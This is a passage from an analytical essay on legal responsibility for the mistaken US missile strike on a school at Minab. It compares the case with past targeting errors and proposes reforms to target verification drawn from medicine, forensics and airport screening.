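Many states define feasible precautions as those practicable or practically possible in the circumstances at the time, taking both humanitarian and military considerations into account. A pilot under fire therefore has to do much less than a planner with a month to prepare. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the Minab strike, argues that the standard requires at least reasonably current data. It says a record that was years out of date could hardly be enough for a fixed building whose change of use was visible in unclassified satellite images.

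The Pentagon's best reply would be that staff could not re-examine a thousand targets by 28 February. That may well be true, but the attackers chose the number and the date. If an attacker's own hurry counts as one of the circumstances, he can make almost any check unfeasible by starting early. The treaty has no explicit rule on this. But the duty of constant care also covers planning, so the better reading is that haste excuses a missing check only where waiting would have caused a real military disadvantage.

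What is feasible also depends on rank. The one specialist left on CENTCOM's civilian-harm team could not have reviewed the whole list, but the defense secretary could have kept the other nine. Kumar cites commentators who argue that the duty to gather information can extend to the highest levels of command. Their argument is persuasive as an account of what a state owes civilians, but no rule of war sets how many analysts a military must employ, and convicting anyone over a staffing decision would be very hard.

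### Doubt that nobody has

Article 52 of the protocol requires attackers to presume that a school, house or place of worship is not in military use if there is doubt. Earlier editions of the Pentagon's manual stated that customary law contained no presumption of civilian status. In the July 2023 revision, the Pentagon reversed that position and recognised a legal duty to presume that people and objects are protected "unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives". Kumar still treated the 2023 text as current in April 2026.

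The revision was an improvement, but it does little about outdated records. In the eye clinic case, the available information is the target record, which lists the building as an ammunition depot. The planner has no doubt, so the presumption does not apply. The presumption would help if he saw a photograph of a queue of patients and could not tell what they were waiting for, but only the duty to verify requires anyone to look for one.

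### How far a commander may rely on others

A commander cannot inspect every target in person, so the law has to let him rely on other people. The usual test is whether a reasonable commander in his position, with the information he had or should have obtained, would have believed the target was military.

A well-known precedent holds that a commander can be wrong without being guilty. In 1944 the German general Lothar Rendulic devastated northern Norway because he expected Soviet forces to pursue him, but they did not. An American military tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him on that charge in 1948 because it judged the situation as it had appeared to him at the time. But the reasonable-commander test requires more than sincerity, since a commander who is too lazy to check the facts can still sincerely believe he is right.

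According to Just Security, American doctrine makes CENTCOM's targeting officers, its lawyers and the approving commander share responsibility with the Defense Intelligence Agency for confirming a target. Targeting officers must review intelligence from all sources instead of accepting an inherited label. Just Security's reading is slightly generous to the doctrine, which also makes vetting by outside agencies optional.

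Relying on another office's check is easier to defend when that office has agreed to do it and there is no sign that the check has failed. A CENTCOM officer could reasonably assume that the DIA had looked at a site in the past few years, but that assumption is much weaker if the database has marked the record as overdue for review. An officer also has some basis for relying on the absence of a software warning if they know that the program compares records with recent images, but not if they only vaguely expect it to flag problems.

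Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that at Minab, AI fed faulty intelligence into decisions at unprecedented speed and left fewer chances to verify it. That may be right, but the legal duty to verify still falls on the people who decided how much time to leave for checking.

### When nobody knows enough

The harder problem is that each person's belief may be reasonable even when the institution as a whole has the facts to correct it. Suppose that a planner puts the chance that the depot has changed use at about 1 in 50. Clues then turn up in four different offices. An imagery analyst sees a new gate, a database manager notices that the record is overdue for review, an intelligence report records that the brigade has moved, and a contractor finds a public map with a clinic on it. Suppose also that the clues are independent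 and that each is three times as likely if the site has changed use as if it has not.

Someone who has seen only one of the four clues should estimate about a 6 percent chance that the record is wrong. With all four, the estimate would rise to about 62 percent. Nobody in the building has seen all four, so nobody has knowingly ignored a 62 percent risk.

Criminal law generally requires that one person have a guilty mind. American courts have occasionally combined what different employees knew to convict a company, and a federal appeals court upheld such a conviction of a Boston bank in 1987. The International Criminal Court tries only individuals, so it could not convict an army this way. But a state is responsible for what all of its agencies do, so the United States cannot escape responsibility by arguing that the DIA had the information and CENTCOM fired the missile.

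This is why it matters which kind of responsibility people mean when they ask who should answer for a strike.

| Kind of responsibility | Who answers | What has to be shown | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| State responsibility | The government | Its forces broke a rule of war | Reparation, and a duty to investigate and to prosecute any crimes |
| War crime | An individual | A serious violation, committed with intent or, on many views, recklessness | Criminal trial |
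| Military discipline | A service member | Failure to perform a duty, which can be through negligence | Anything from a reprimand to a court martial |

Lawyers disagree about whether a state breaks the law if its forces hit a civilian building by reasonable mistake. One view is that the target must actually be military, whatever anyone believed. The American view is that a reasonable belief held in good faith is enough. Under both views the state breaks the law if the belief was unreasonable, so when a strike relied on an outdated record, the dispute is usually about whether someone should have checked it.

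### Intent, recklessness and honest mistake

An honest mistake can defeat a criminal charge because the person lacked the knowledge the crime requires. The Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court, makes it a war crime to intentionally direct attacks against civilian objects. Just Security concludes that an error from an old database falls well short of an intentional attack on a civilian object if nobody in the chain knew the building was a school.

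Recklessness lies between intent and carelessness. It means knowingly taking a serious and unjustified risk, rather than failing to notice a risk one should have noticed. The Yugoslavia tribunal accepted recklessness as enough in some cases. In its 2003 Galić judgment, about the shelling and sniping of Sarajevo, it held that someone who recklessly attacks civilians acts "wilfully". Kumar cites this and similar authorities but acknowledges that scholars don't all agree. In the American military, "willfully" generally means deliberately, so recklessness would not be enough.

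The two reported explanations for Minab could have very different legal consequences. A targeteer who wrongly relied on Maven was perhaps negligent, while a commander who knowingly waived an overdue review may have been reckless, if the risk was large enough.

People may disagree about how large the risk has to be. At the hypothetical rate of 1 percent a year used earlier, a seven-year-old record has about a 7 percent chance of being wrong. Many people would consider that an outrageous risk to take with a building that could be full of children, but the commander might reply that 93 percent is good odds in a war. About seven of 100 such records would be wrong, but courts usually judge attacks one at a time, which makes the individual attacks easier to defend than the policy that produced them.

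Even the waived warnings would not satisfy every legal test. Under command responsibility, a commander can be guilty of crimes committed by subordinates, but according to Just Security, this would require evidence that commanders were specifically warned of the misclassification. A warning that a record is old is less specific, though it might be enough under a recklessness standard.

The duty to cancel an attack continues after the first explosion. According to Just Security, the principal moved pupils to a prayer room after the first impact and phoned their parents, and the second missile then hit that room. If several minutes passed between the two, investigators should ask whether anyone watching could have called off the remaining missiles. But one father remembered the later blasts coming five or ten seconds apart, which would have left no time for anyone to react.

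### What happened after Belgrade, Kunduz and Kabul

In June 2000 a committee advising the Yugoslavia tribunal's prosecutor reported on NATO's bombing campaign. It found that the aircrew who bombed the Chinese embassy should bear no responsibility for having been given the wrong target. It also thought that holding senior leaders criminally responsible would be inappropriate, because officials of another agency had given them wrong information.

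That finding is easy to accept for the crew, who could not check an address in Belgrade from a bomber at night. Its treatment of the leaders is more troubling as a general rule. If leaders can rely on another agency, and that agency's staff expect the leaders' reviewers to catch mistakes, then nobody has to answer for a mistake that both groups miss. The committee did not need to resolve this, because the leaders in 1999 apparently had no warning that the location was doubtful. Its reasoning would be a much weaker defence for commanders who had been told that their records were overdue for review.

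The committee also argued that if precautions work in a very high percentage of cases, a few failures do not necessarily make them inadequate. This argument is reasonable, but it has the same weakness as Hamre's 99.9 percent figure. The committee had assumed that NATO's public statements were generally reliable.

After Kunduz, the United States came closer to admitting a violation. In April 2016 the military announced that it had disciplined 16 people, including a general. The penalties ranged from counselling and letters of reprimand to removal from command, and nobody was court-martialled. The military accepted that some personnel had failed to comply with the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict. But it denied that the attack was a war crime, because that label "is typically reserved for intentional acts". This reasoning did not account for recklessness, which would have been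 difficult to charge against a crew who said they were certain, though perhaps less difficult against those who sent them out without a no-strike list.

In December 2021 the Pentagon announced that it would take no disciplinary action over the Kabul strike. The inspector general, Said, had found no violation of law. The Pentagon's spokesman, John Kirby, described a breakdown in process and said it was not the result of negligence or misconduct. A process can fail without anyone in it being negligent, as the four clues show. When that happens, the state should at least explain publicly how the process failed, but Said's full report is still classified.

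For Minab, Just Security suggests a charge of dereliction of duty under Article 92 of the American military code. A prosecutor would have to prove that a service member had a duty, knew or should have known about it, and neglected it, but not that anyone meant to hit a school. This is the most realistic of the criminal charges, but it applies only to people in uniform. The DIA also employs many civilians, and the contract analyst who misplaced the target in Belgrade worked for the CIA.

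The second problem is proving whose duty it was, because when several people share a duty, each can plausibly say that it belonged to someone else. After the 1994 helicopter shootdown, the Air Force tried only one person, Captain Jim Wang, who supervised the controllers on the radar aircraft. A military jury acquitted him of dereliction of duty in 1995.

### The UN mission on Minab

The sharpest official finding on Minab came in September 2026 from the UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran, which the Human Rights Council had set up in 2022. The mission also found that Iranian authorities had committed crimes against humanity in their crackdown on protesters, so its findings are hard to dismiss as biased in Tehran's favour. The Times of Israel's *UN mission* reports that the experts interviewed 73 people and studied satellite images, photographs and videos. They applied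 a standard of "reasonable grounds to believe", which is lower than the proof beyond reasonable doubt a criminal court requires.

Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the mission concluded the school building was the intended point of impact, so the damage did not come from a stray missile or from the attack on the base next door. The mission found no evidence that anyone was using the school for military purposes. It blamed the United States for failing to update its databases and to confirm that the building was military. In its view, this failure "went beyond mere negligence" and made the attack indiscriminate and therefore a war crime.

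Under the law of war, even a precise missile strike is indiscriminate if it is not directed at a specific military objective. The attackers picked out a building without establishing that it was a military objective.

The mission's claim about recklessness is harder to assess. It wrote that the United States had struck the school while "being aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object". As quoted by The Times of Israel, this sentence attributes the awareness to a country. The evidence reported alongside it consists of murals, signs and playgrounds that anyone could have seen, which is strong evidence that the United States should have known of the risk. A criminal court would need proof that a particular officer did know, and the evidence for that is weaker.

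In *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, Rona (2026) thought the mission could have said more to make a convincing case. CNN's account of waived warnings might supply some of what is missing, if investigators can connect a warning to this record and to the person who dismissed it.

American officials responded without addressing the evidence. The Pentagon declined to comment on an outside organisation's report and said its own investigation was continuing. A White House spokeswoman, Anna Kelly, said the Human Rights Council had "accomplished nothing for human rights" and that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict. The State Department said it gave the findings no credibility and noted that the administration had withdrawn from the council.

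Officials have mostly insisted that the United States would not deliberately target a school. The Daily Beast's *U.S. Suspected of War Crimes After School Missile Strike* quotes Trump's remark in June that "nobody" had attacked the school on purpose. This is probably true, but it doesn't address the mission's accusation that the United States was reckless.

### Where the lawyers disagree

A few lawyers think mistaken strikes like this one may be lawful. Kumar describes Brian Cox, a retired military lawyer, as generally sceptical that they break the law. The American manual partly supports this view, stating that poor military judgement, such as a mistake that kills civilians, is not by itself a breach of the duty to take precautions. A defender of the strike could argue that officers trusted an official record in good faith and that the law does not punish them for being wrong.

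This argument works only if it was reasonable to rely on the record, and on the public evidence it was not. The building could not move, the changes had been visible for years, and a recent image would have cost far less than a Tomahawk. More than 100 international law experts based in the United States said in a joint statement on 2 April that the strike probably violated the law of war and could also be a war crime if those responsible were reckless. Just Security also finds a breach of the duty to verify but doubts that the strike meets the Rome Statute's definition of a war crime. Rona (2026) had warned in March, in *The Iranian School Strike*, that not every violation of the rules is a war crime.

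The UN mission went further than this, and further than an earlier UN commission that examined an American strike on a mosque in Syria that killed 38 people. Kumar reports that the commission found American forces had failed to take all feasible precautions, in violation of the law of war. The United States did not accept fault.

The best-supported conclusion about Minab is that the attack breached the duty to take precautions, whichever anonymous officials are right. Whether it was also a war crime depends on what particular people knew, and the evidence for that is in computer logs and interviews that CENTCOM has not released. *The Limits of the Law of Armed Conflict* (Trumbull, 2026) argues that this body of law is poorly suited to giving the public the clarity it wants straight after an attack. That is a good reason for outsiders to be careful about calling anyone a criminal, and also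 a reason for the government to release what it knows.

International law requires states to investigate credible allegations of war crimes by their own forces. Kumar doubts that the Pentagon's administrative inquiry can satisfy this duty. She writes that past American inquiries looked at whether troops had followed the rules of engagement and did not investigate the strikes as possible war crimes. The US military code also has no separate offences for war crimes, so prosecutors would have to use general offences such as murder or manslaughter, which are poorly suited to a bad targeting decision.

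### Could another court decide?

Iran says it is trying to establish who is legally responsible for the Minab school strike. *Iran Launches Legal Action Against US Over Deadly Minab School Strike* (2026), a summary of Iranian state television by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that Majid Ansari, Iran's vice president for legal affairs, claimed Tehran had submitted evidence to courts in the United States and four European countries. He said some lawsuits had been filed and others were still being registered.

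These cases face serious obstacles even with good evidence. In 2012 the International Court of Justice ruled that Italy had to respect Germany's immunity from lawsuits over what German forces did in the Second World War, and European courts could apply the same rule to the United States. American courts are also reluctant to review the military's choice of targets. In 1998 the United States destroyed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan with cruise missiles because it believed the plant was linked to chemical weapons. The owners denied this and sued, but in 2010 a federal appeals court dismissed the case as a political question, without deciding what the factory had made.

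Ansari said Iran was also considering the International Criminal Court. Neither Iran nor the United States is a member, but Iran could accept the court's jurisdiction over crimes on its territory. It could not limit that jurisdiction to American crimes, so the prosecutor could also examine Iran's conduct in the period covered.

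## Changes that would make each check count

Any court ruling on the Minab strike would come years afterwards, but changes to target review could expose a false record before anyone fires. The evidence for these changes ranges from more than a million recorded checks at one European airport to little more than common sense.

### Recording how anyone knows

A target folder could record, next to each important fact, who established it, how, when and with what confidence. For the eye clinic, the entry on function might read "ammunition depot, from one imagery report, last confirmed six years ago, present occupant unknown". That would give a reviewer much more reason to recheck the building's function than "ammunition depot" alone.

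This change would very probably have prevented the Belgrade bombing, because, as Hamre argued, senior officers would have questioned the street-number method if they had known about it. In testimony that the CIA published, Tenet likewise thought that anyone who proposes a target in a city should state how confident they are in its location and what evidence they have.

An analyst who writes a new entry already knows where the information came from, so recording the source takes a few minutes. If nobody remembers where an older entry came from, "unknown" is an honest and useful answer because it shows reviewers where to start. The record would also help after a strike. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) called for investigators to consider what those responsible for the Minab attack knew, or should have known, about the school before and during the attack, and investigators could establish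 much of this from dated entries.

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist is a well-studied example of a form meant to make people check. *Evaluation of a countrywide implementation*, a study of the checklist in Madagascar, cites the checklist's original results. Staff carried out six basic safety steps 66 percent of the time, up from 33 percent. Deaths fell from 1.5 to 0.8 percent of patients, and complications from 17 to 11 percent.

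Later results were uneven. *World Health Organization (WHO) surgical safety checklist implementation* reports almost 30 percent lower odds of death at a Chilean hospital, but no significant fall in deaths or complications in Ontario. In Scotland, deaths fell by 36.6 percent, according to *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*, but hospitals there introduced the checklist as part of a wider safety programme. A review of 25 studies is titled *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*.

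In *Multiple Interacting Factors Influence Adherence, and Outcomes Associated with Surgical Safety Checklists*, Gagliardi, Straus and colleagues (2014) interviewed 51 nurses, surgeons and anaesthetists in Ontario and found that staff went through the surgical safety checklist inconsistently and often recorded it as complete when it was not. A target folder should therefore ask for something that is hard to supply without looking, such as the date of the latest image and what people in it are doing, rather than a box marked "function verified", which is too easy to tick.

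### Expiry dates that block

Commands already limit how old the intelligence behind a target may be, but people can waive or overlook the limit. Under a blocking rule, the software would not add an expired target to an approved list until somebody attached a recent image and described what it showed. The rule would not have helped in Belgrade, where an analyst had created the false entry only weeks before the strike.

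Minab is the obvious case for the rule, because the target record still classed the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility years after the site had changed. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* relays an earlier report that targeting officials relied on satellite imagery about seven years old that did not show the school. This is puzzling because a commercial image from 2018 showed the painted walls and the football pitch. The officials' imagery may have been older or less clear than reported, or it may have shown the school without anyone recognising it. A block would have forced someone to get a new image, but that person would still have had to recognise the school in it.

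People ignore warnings when most are false. They also ignore them because dismissing one takes a second, while checking the target takes perhaps 20 minutes. A block makes checking the quickest way to proceed. *Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert* (2010), by Brian Strom and colleagues, reports a hospital trial of a similar block. The software almost completely blocked doctors from prescribing a blood thinner together with an antibiotic that makes it more dangerous. Doctors dropped the order in 57 percent of cases, compared with about 14 percent under the hospitals' standard practice. But the researchers ended the trial early because the block had delayed treatment for four patients.

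A target block needs exceptions for the same reason. A senior officer could lift it, but only for one target at a time and with a written reason. The number of blocks should also stay manageable. A force could check ordinary buildings every year and structures that civilians can't easily use, such as runways and dry docks, every five years. With 400 ordinary buildings and 600 other structures, that makes about 520 checks a year. At 20 minutes each, one analyst could do them in just over a month.

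### Looking at something other than the record

For each target, someone should have to find evidence from outside the record, such as a new image, a public map, a phone directory or an aid group's list of schools. The phone book would have been enough in Belgrade, as would a recent satellite image or the school's own website in Minab. Because the satellite images are public, the conclusion about Minab doesn't depend on what unnamed officials remember.

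The check should require positive evidence that the site is still military. If an analyst finds nothing on a public map, the compound could still be a clinic, because many small clinics don't appear on any map. An enemy could also label a depot as a school, so a civilian label should lead to a closer look before anyone removes the target from the list.

For this check, a planner with 1,000 targets has to find out what 1,000 buildings are, which is much easier than listing every school and clinic in a country. The check doesn't need a complete database of the world's cities, which Tenet was right to say nobody can keep.

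The risk to secrecy is a bigger problem with outside checks than the time they take. An officer who asks an aid group about one compound may reveal the target. The officer could instead ask for a list of every school and clinic in the province.

A second check is more independent if the reviewer can't see the first answer. The Houston Forensic Science Center, a public crime laboratory, has tried this with comparisons of fired bullets and cartridge cases. Its second examiners can normally read the first examiner's notes and conclusions. When the laboratory hid them, the two examiners reached different conclusions in 8 of 40 cases, and settled all eight by discussing the evidence (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019, *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory*). The study doesn't give the disagreement rate when examiners can see the first answer, so it can't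 show how many of these disagreements would otherwise have stayed hidden.

### A name for each fact

One named person could be responsible for each fact in a folder. When that person changes jobs, a successor would have to accept the entry or mark it as unverified. In the Iraq shootdown, two controllers could each have thought the other was responsible for the helicopters, and naming one of them would have prevented that confusion. The control-room experiments also support the idea, because people who expected feedback on their own performance checked about as well with a partner as alone.

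A named verifier may become a scapegoat. After Belgrade, a lawyer for one of the punished CIA employees said this had happened to them. Hamre told Congress that when people make honest mistakes, officials should examine whether the systems guiding those people allow too many failures.

It is fairest to hold verifiers responsible for looking and reporting honestly, not for being right. They should be able to write "not established" without a penalty, and a commander who approves the target anyway would then be responsible for the risk. Managers who give one analyst 500 facts to verify and no access to new images should answer for the errors.

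### Somebody to argue that the site is civilian

Another reviewer could have the job of making the best case that a site is civilian. For the eye clinic, she would work out what a clinic should look like from above, perhaps with minibuses in the morning, a queue at the door and no guards. Then she would look for those signs, and the commander would read her case alongside the target brief.

The evidence for assigned critics is not very encouraging. Charlan Nemeth and colleagues, in *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), found that a person who really disagreed improved a group's thinking more than someone assigned to disagree. A reviewer who has to object to 40 targets in a week may end up writing much the same objection to each.

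A civilian-harm specialist with her own map of schools would do better, because she would bring new evidence as well as a contrary opinion. At an hour per target, she couldn't examine everything, but she could take the sites that other checks had left in doubt and a random sample of the rest. The sample is important because an old record can look convincing enough that other checks don't question it.

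### The power to stop a strike

Anyone who doubts a target should be able to call a desk staffed day and night by people who know what is on the strike list and can pause an attack. The caller shouldn't have to prove that the target is wrong. If the target is a fixed building, the staff should hold the strike until someone produces evidence of what the building is.

The officer who doubted the Belgrade target phoned Naples three days before the bombing, but he didn't know that the building was on the target list. The staff of a halt desk could have told him that his question was urgent, which might have prevented the bombing, but he would still have had to call them.

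In Kunduz, a pause could have saved lives even after the attack began. If headquarters had ordered the crew to stop as soon as the charity phoned, before asking questions, it could have ended the attack up to 18 minutes sooner.

Many oil and construction companies have a similar rule, called stop-work authority, which lets any worker halt a job that seems unsafe. There are few good measurements of its effect on accidents, and giving workers this power is easier than getting them to use it. Workers on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig had it in 2010, but nobody used it in time to prevent the blowout that killed 11 people. The officer on the radar aircraft over Iraq could also have called off the attack but said nothing.

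In Toyota's factories, a worker who sees a problem pulls a cord, a team leader comes to look, and the line stops only if they can't fix the problem quickly. A halt desk could work the same way, with each call starting a short check and most calls ending without a cancelled strike.

Delay can also kill people. If troops are under fire, the desk may have only a minute or two, after which the ground commander should decide. But a strike on a building that will still be there tomorrow can usually wait.

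### A daily limit

A command could limit the number of targets it approves each day to the number its staff can properly check. If 20 reviewers each work ten hours a day, and checking one target takes 90 minutes of reviewer time, the limit is 133 targets a day. At that rate, approving 1,000 targets would take about seven and a half days. The limit applies to approvals, so a force that checks its targets before a war could still strike 1,000 of them on the first day.

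This measure is the most open to the objection that delay can lead to deaths. A missile launcher left alone for a week could kill more people than a mistaken strike. A command could put launchers and other urgent threats first and leave buildings with old records until later, as it probably should have done in Minab. Commanders would also be tempted to raise the limit by shortening the checks, so someone outside the operation should decide how much time each check needs.

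The European Union has a comparable rule for airport screeners, who may inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a stretch. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* points out that little is known about how screeners' performance changes over time. A limit on targets would be just as arbitrary unless the command measured how many errors its reviewers catch at different speeds.

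### Planting errors

Airports measure their screeners' performance with software that inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag, usually in 1 to 4 percent of bags. If the screener presses the alarm button, the software immediately shows whether the threat was fake. If it was, the screener inspects the bag again without the inserted picture.

People miss rare things more often than common ones, so planted threats may also keep screeners alert. Hopkin's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes an experiment in which screeners searched five sets of bags. They found a larger share of the threats in the fourth set, where threats were common, and still did better in the fifth, where threats were rare again.

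In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million planted threats shown to 728 screeners at one European airport. Screeners who caught more planted threats also did better in covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with about 1.5 times the odds of passing a covert test.

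Airport screeners found 79 percent of the items in covert tests and a larger share of the planted ones, so planted errors would probably make target reviewers look better than they are. The data didn't show how often screeners raised false alarms, which a command would need to know.

A reliable score takes many tests. About 100 planted threats per screener were enough for a rough comparison, but it took an average of about 480 to reach the precision that Buser and colleagues consider ideal when a score affects somebody's job. A target reviewer who handles 1,000 folders a year, 3 percent of them planted, would see only 30 planted folders. Scoring whole offices would make more sense, because ten such reviewers would together see 300 a year, enough to estimate a catch rate of 70 percent to within about five percentage points.

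Planted errors also have to look real. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) found that about one planted image in six looked artificial. Threats that lined up badly with the other items in a bag were easier to spot. The paper estimates that without this flaw, the miss rate at the airport it studied would rise only from 11.7 to 12.8 percent. CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, warns that other fields may not be able to make convincing fakes.

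Real mistakes in target databases make good tests for reviewers. When an analyst discovers that a depot has become a clinic, for example, the old record can be used to test whether reviewers who haven't seen the correction catch the error.

Between 2015 and 2018, quality staff at the Houston laboratory submitted 973 mock cases through the police property room, most with invented names and addresses. Analysts completed 901 and recognised 51 as tests, sometimes because the handwriting was too neat for a police officer. The laboratory gives analysts a gift card for spotting a test and fines them a dollar for a wrong guess. Mock cases make up about 5 percent of its work. Hundl and colleagues estimate that a programme like this needs at least two full-time staff.

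One mock case at a laboratory exposed a failure very similar to those in target review. Someone had ticked a box on a drug evidence form to request fingerprint work. A supervisor and then an analyst were supposed to notice it, but both missed it. The laboratory responded by asking a third person to look for the box, although a clearer form might have helped more.

When a command tests an intelligence agency by planting a clinic among the proposed targets, it should count the error as caught only if the agency's response stops the target from being approved. An agency that abstains hasn't caught the error, and counting abstentions as successes can make its score misleading. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) reports that examiners reached no wrong conclusions in 51 mock cases. But they answered "inconclusive" in 40 percent of the comparisons that had a definite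 answer, and the laboratory counted those answers as satisfactory.

Planting a false target is more dangerous than planting a picture of a gun. The quality office would have to withdraw each false target before final approval, and the software that issues strike orders should reject any that the office forgets to withdraw.

### What the screen should show

Decision-support software should show the source of each main fact, the age of the newest evidence, which sources disagree, and which checks nobody has made. For the eye clinic, the screen might show that there is one report of a depot, the newest image is six years old, a public map lists a clinic, and nobody has checked who uses the building now.

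If three databases copied the same report, the screen should show them as one source. It should also distinguish "checked, no problem found" from "not checked", because a blank space could mean either. CENTCOM staff reportedly expected Maven to flag stale information, and a line saying that the software had not checked for it would have corrected them. The software could also hide its recommendation until the reviewer has recorded a judgement, as the Houston laboratory hides the first examiner's conclusion.

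A command can test whether reviewers use such a display by giving it to half of them and leaving the others with the old one. It would then plant folders in which the only clue to the error is an old date or a conflict between sources. Each group would need to review about 90 of these folders to detect a rise in the catch rate from 50 to 70 percent. The command should also count how many correct targets each group rejects, since reviewers could catch every error by rejecting everything.

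Logs that show how long reviewers had a page open are weaker evidence, for the reason that the circuit-board experiment revealed.

CENTCOM could also test for the misunderstanding reported there. During an exercise, it could switch off one of the software's checks, so that the screen lists the check as not made, and count how many reviewers notice. The features that Palantir added to Maven after Minab should go through both tests before anyone relies on them.

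### Which strikes would these changes have stopped?

In the table, "firm" means documents, images or testimony give good reason to think the measure would have exposed the mistake. "Speculative" means the result depends on what somebody would have done next, or on anonymous accounts. A dash means little or no effect.

The independent check in Kunduz counts as firm because headquarters already had the hospital's coordinates, and the crew watched the building for 68 minutes before firing. Most of the Minab entries are speculative because the Pentagon hasn't published its inquiry. Mark Esper, defense secretary during Trump's first term, said in an interview published by The Straits Times that the country should acknowledge its mistakes and fix them. Publishing the inquiry could also settle several of the Minab entries.

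| Measure | Iraq 1994 | Belgrade 1999 | Kunduz 2015 | Kabul 2021 | Minab 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record how, when and how surely | Speculative | Firm | Speculative | Speculative | Speculative |
| Expiry dates that block | – | – | – | – | Speculative |
| One named person for each fact | Speculative | Speculative | Speculative | Speculative | Speculative |
| Independent check | Speculative | Firm | Firm | Speculative | Firm |
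| Reviewer who argues that the site is civilian | – | Speculative | Speculative | Speculative | Speculative |
| Channel to halt a strike | – | Speculative | Firm, but only for ending it sooner | Speculative | Speculative |
| Daily limit on approvals | – | – | – | – | Speculative |
| Planted errors | Speculative | Speculative | Speculative | Speculative | Speculative |
| Screen that lists missing checks | – | Speculative | – | – | Speculative |
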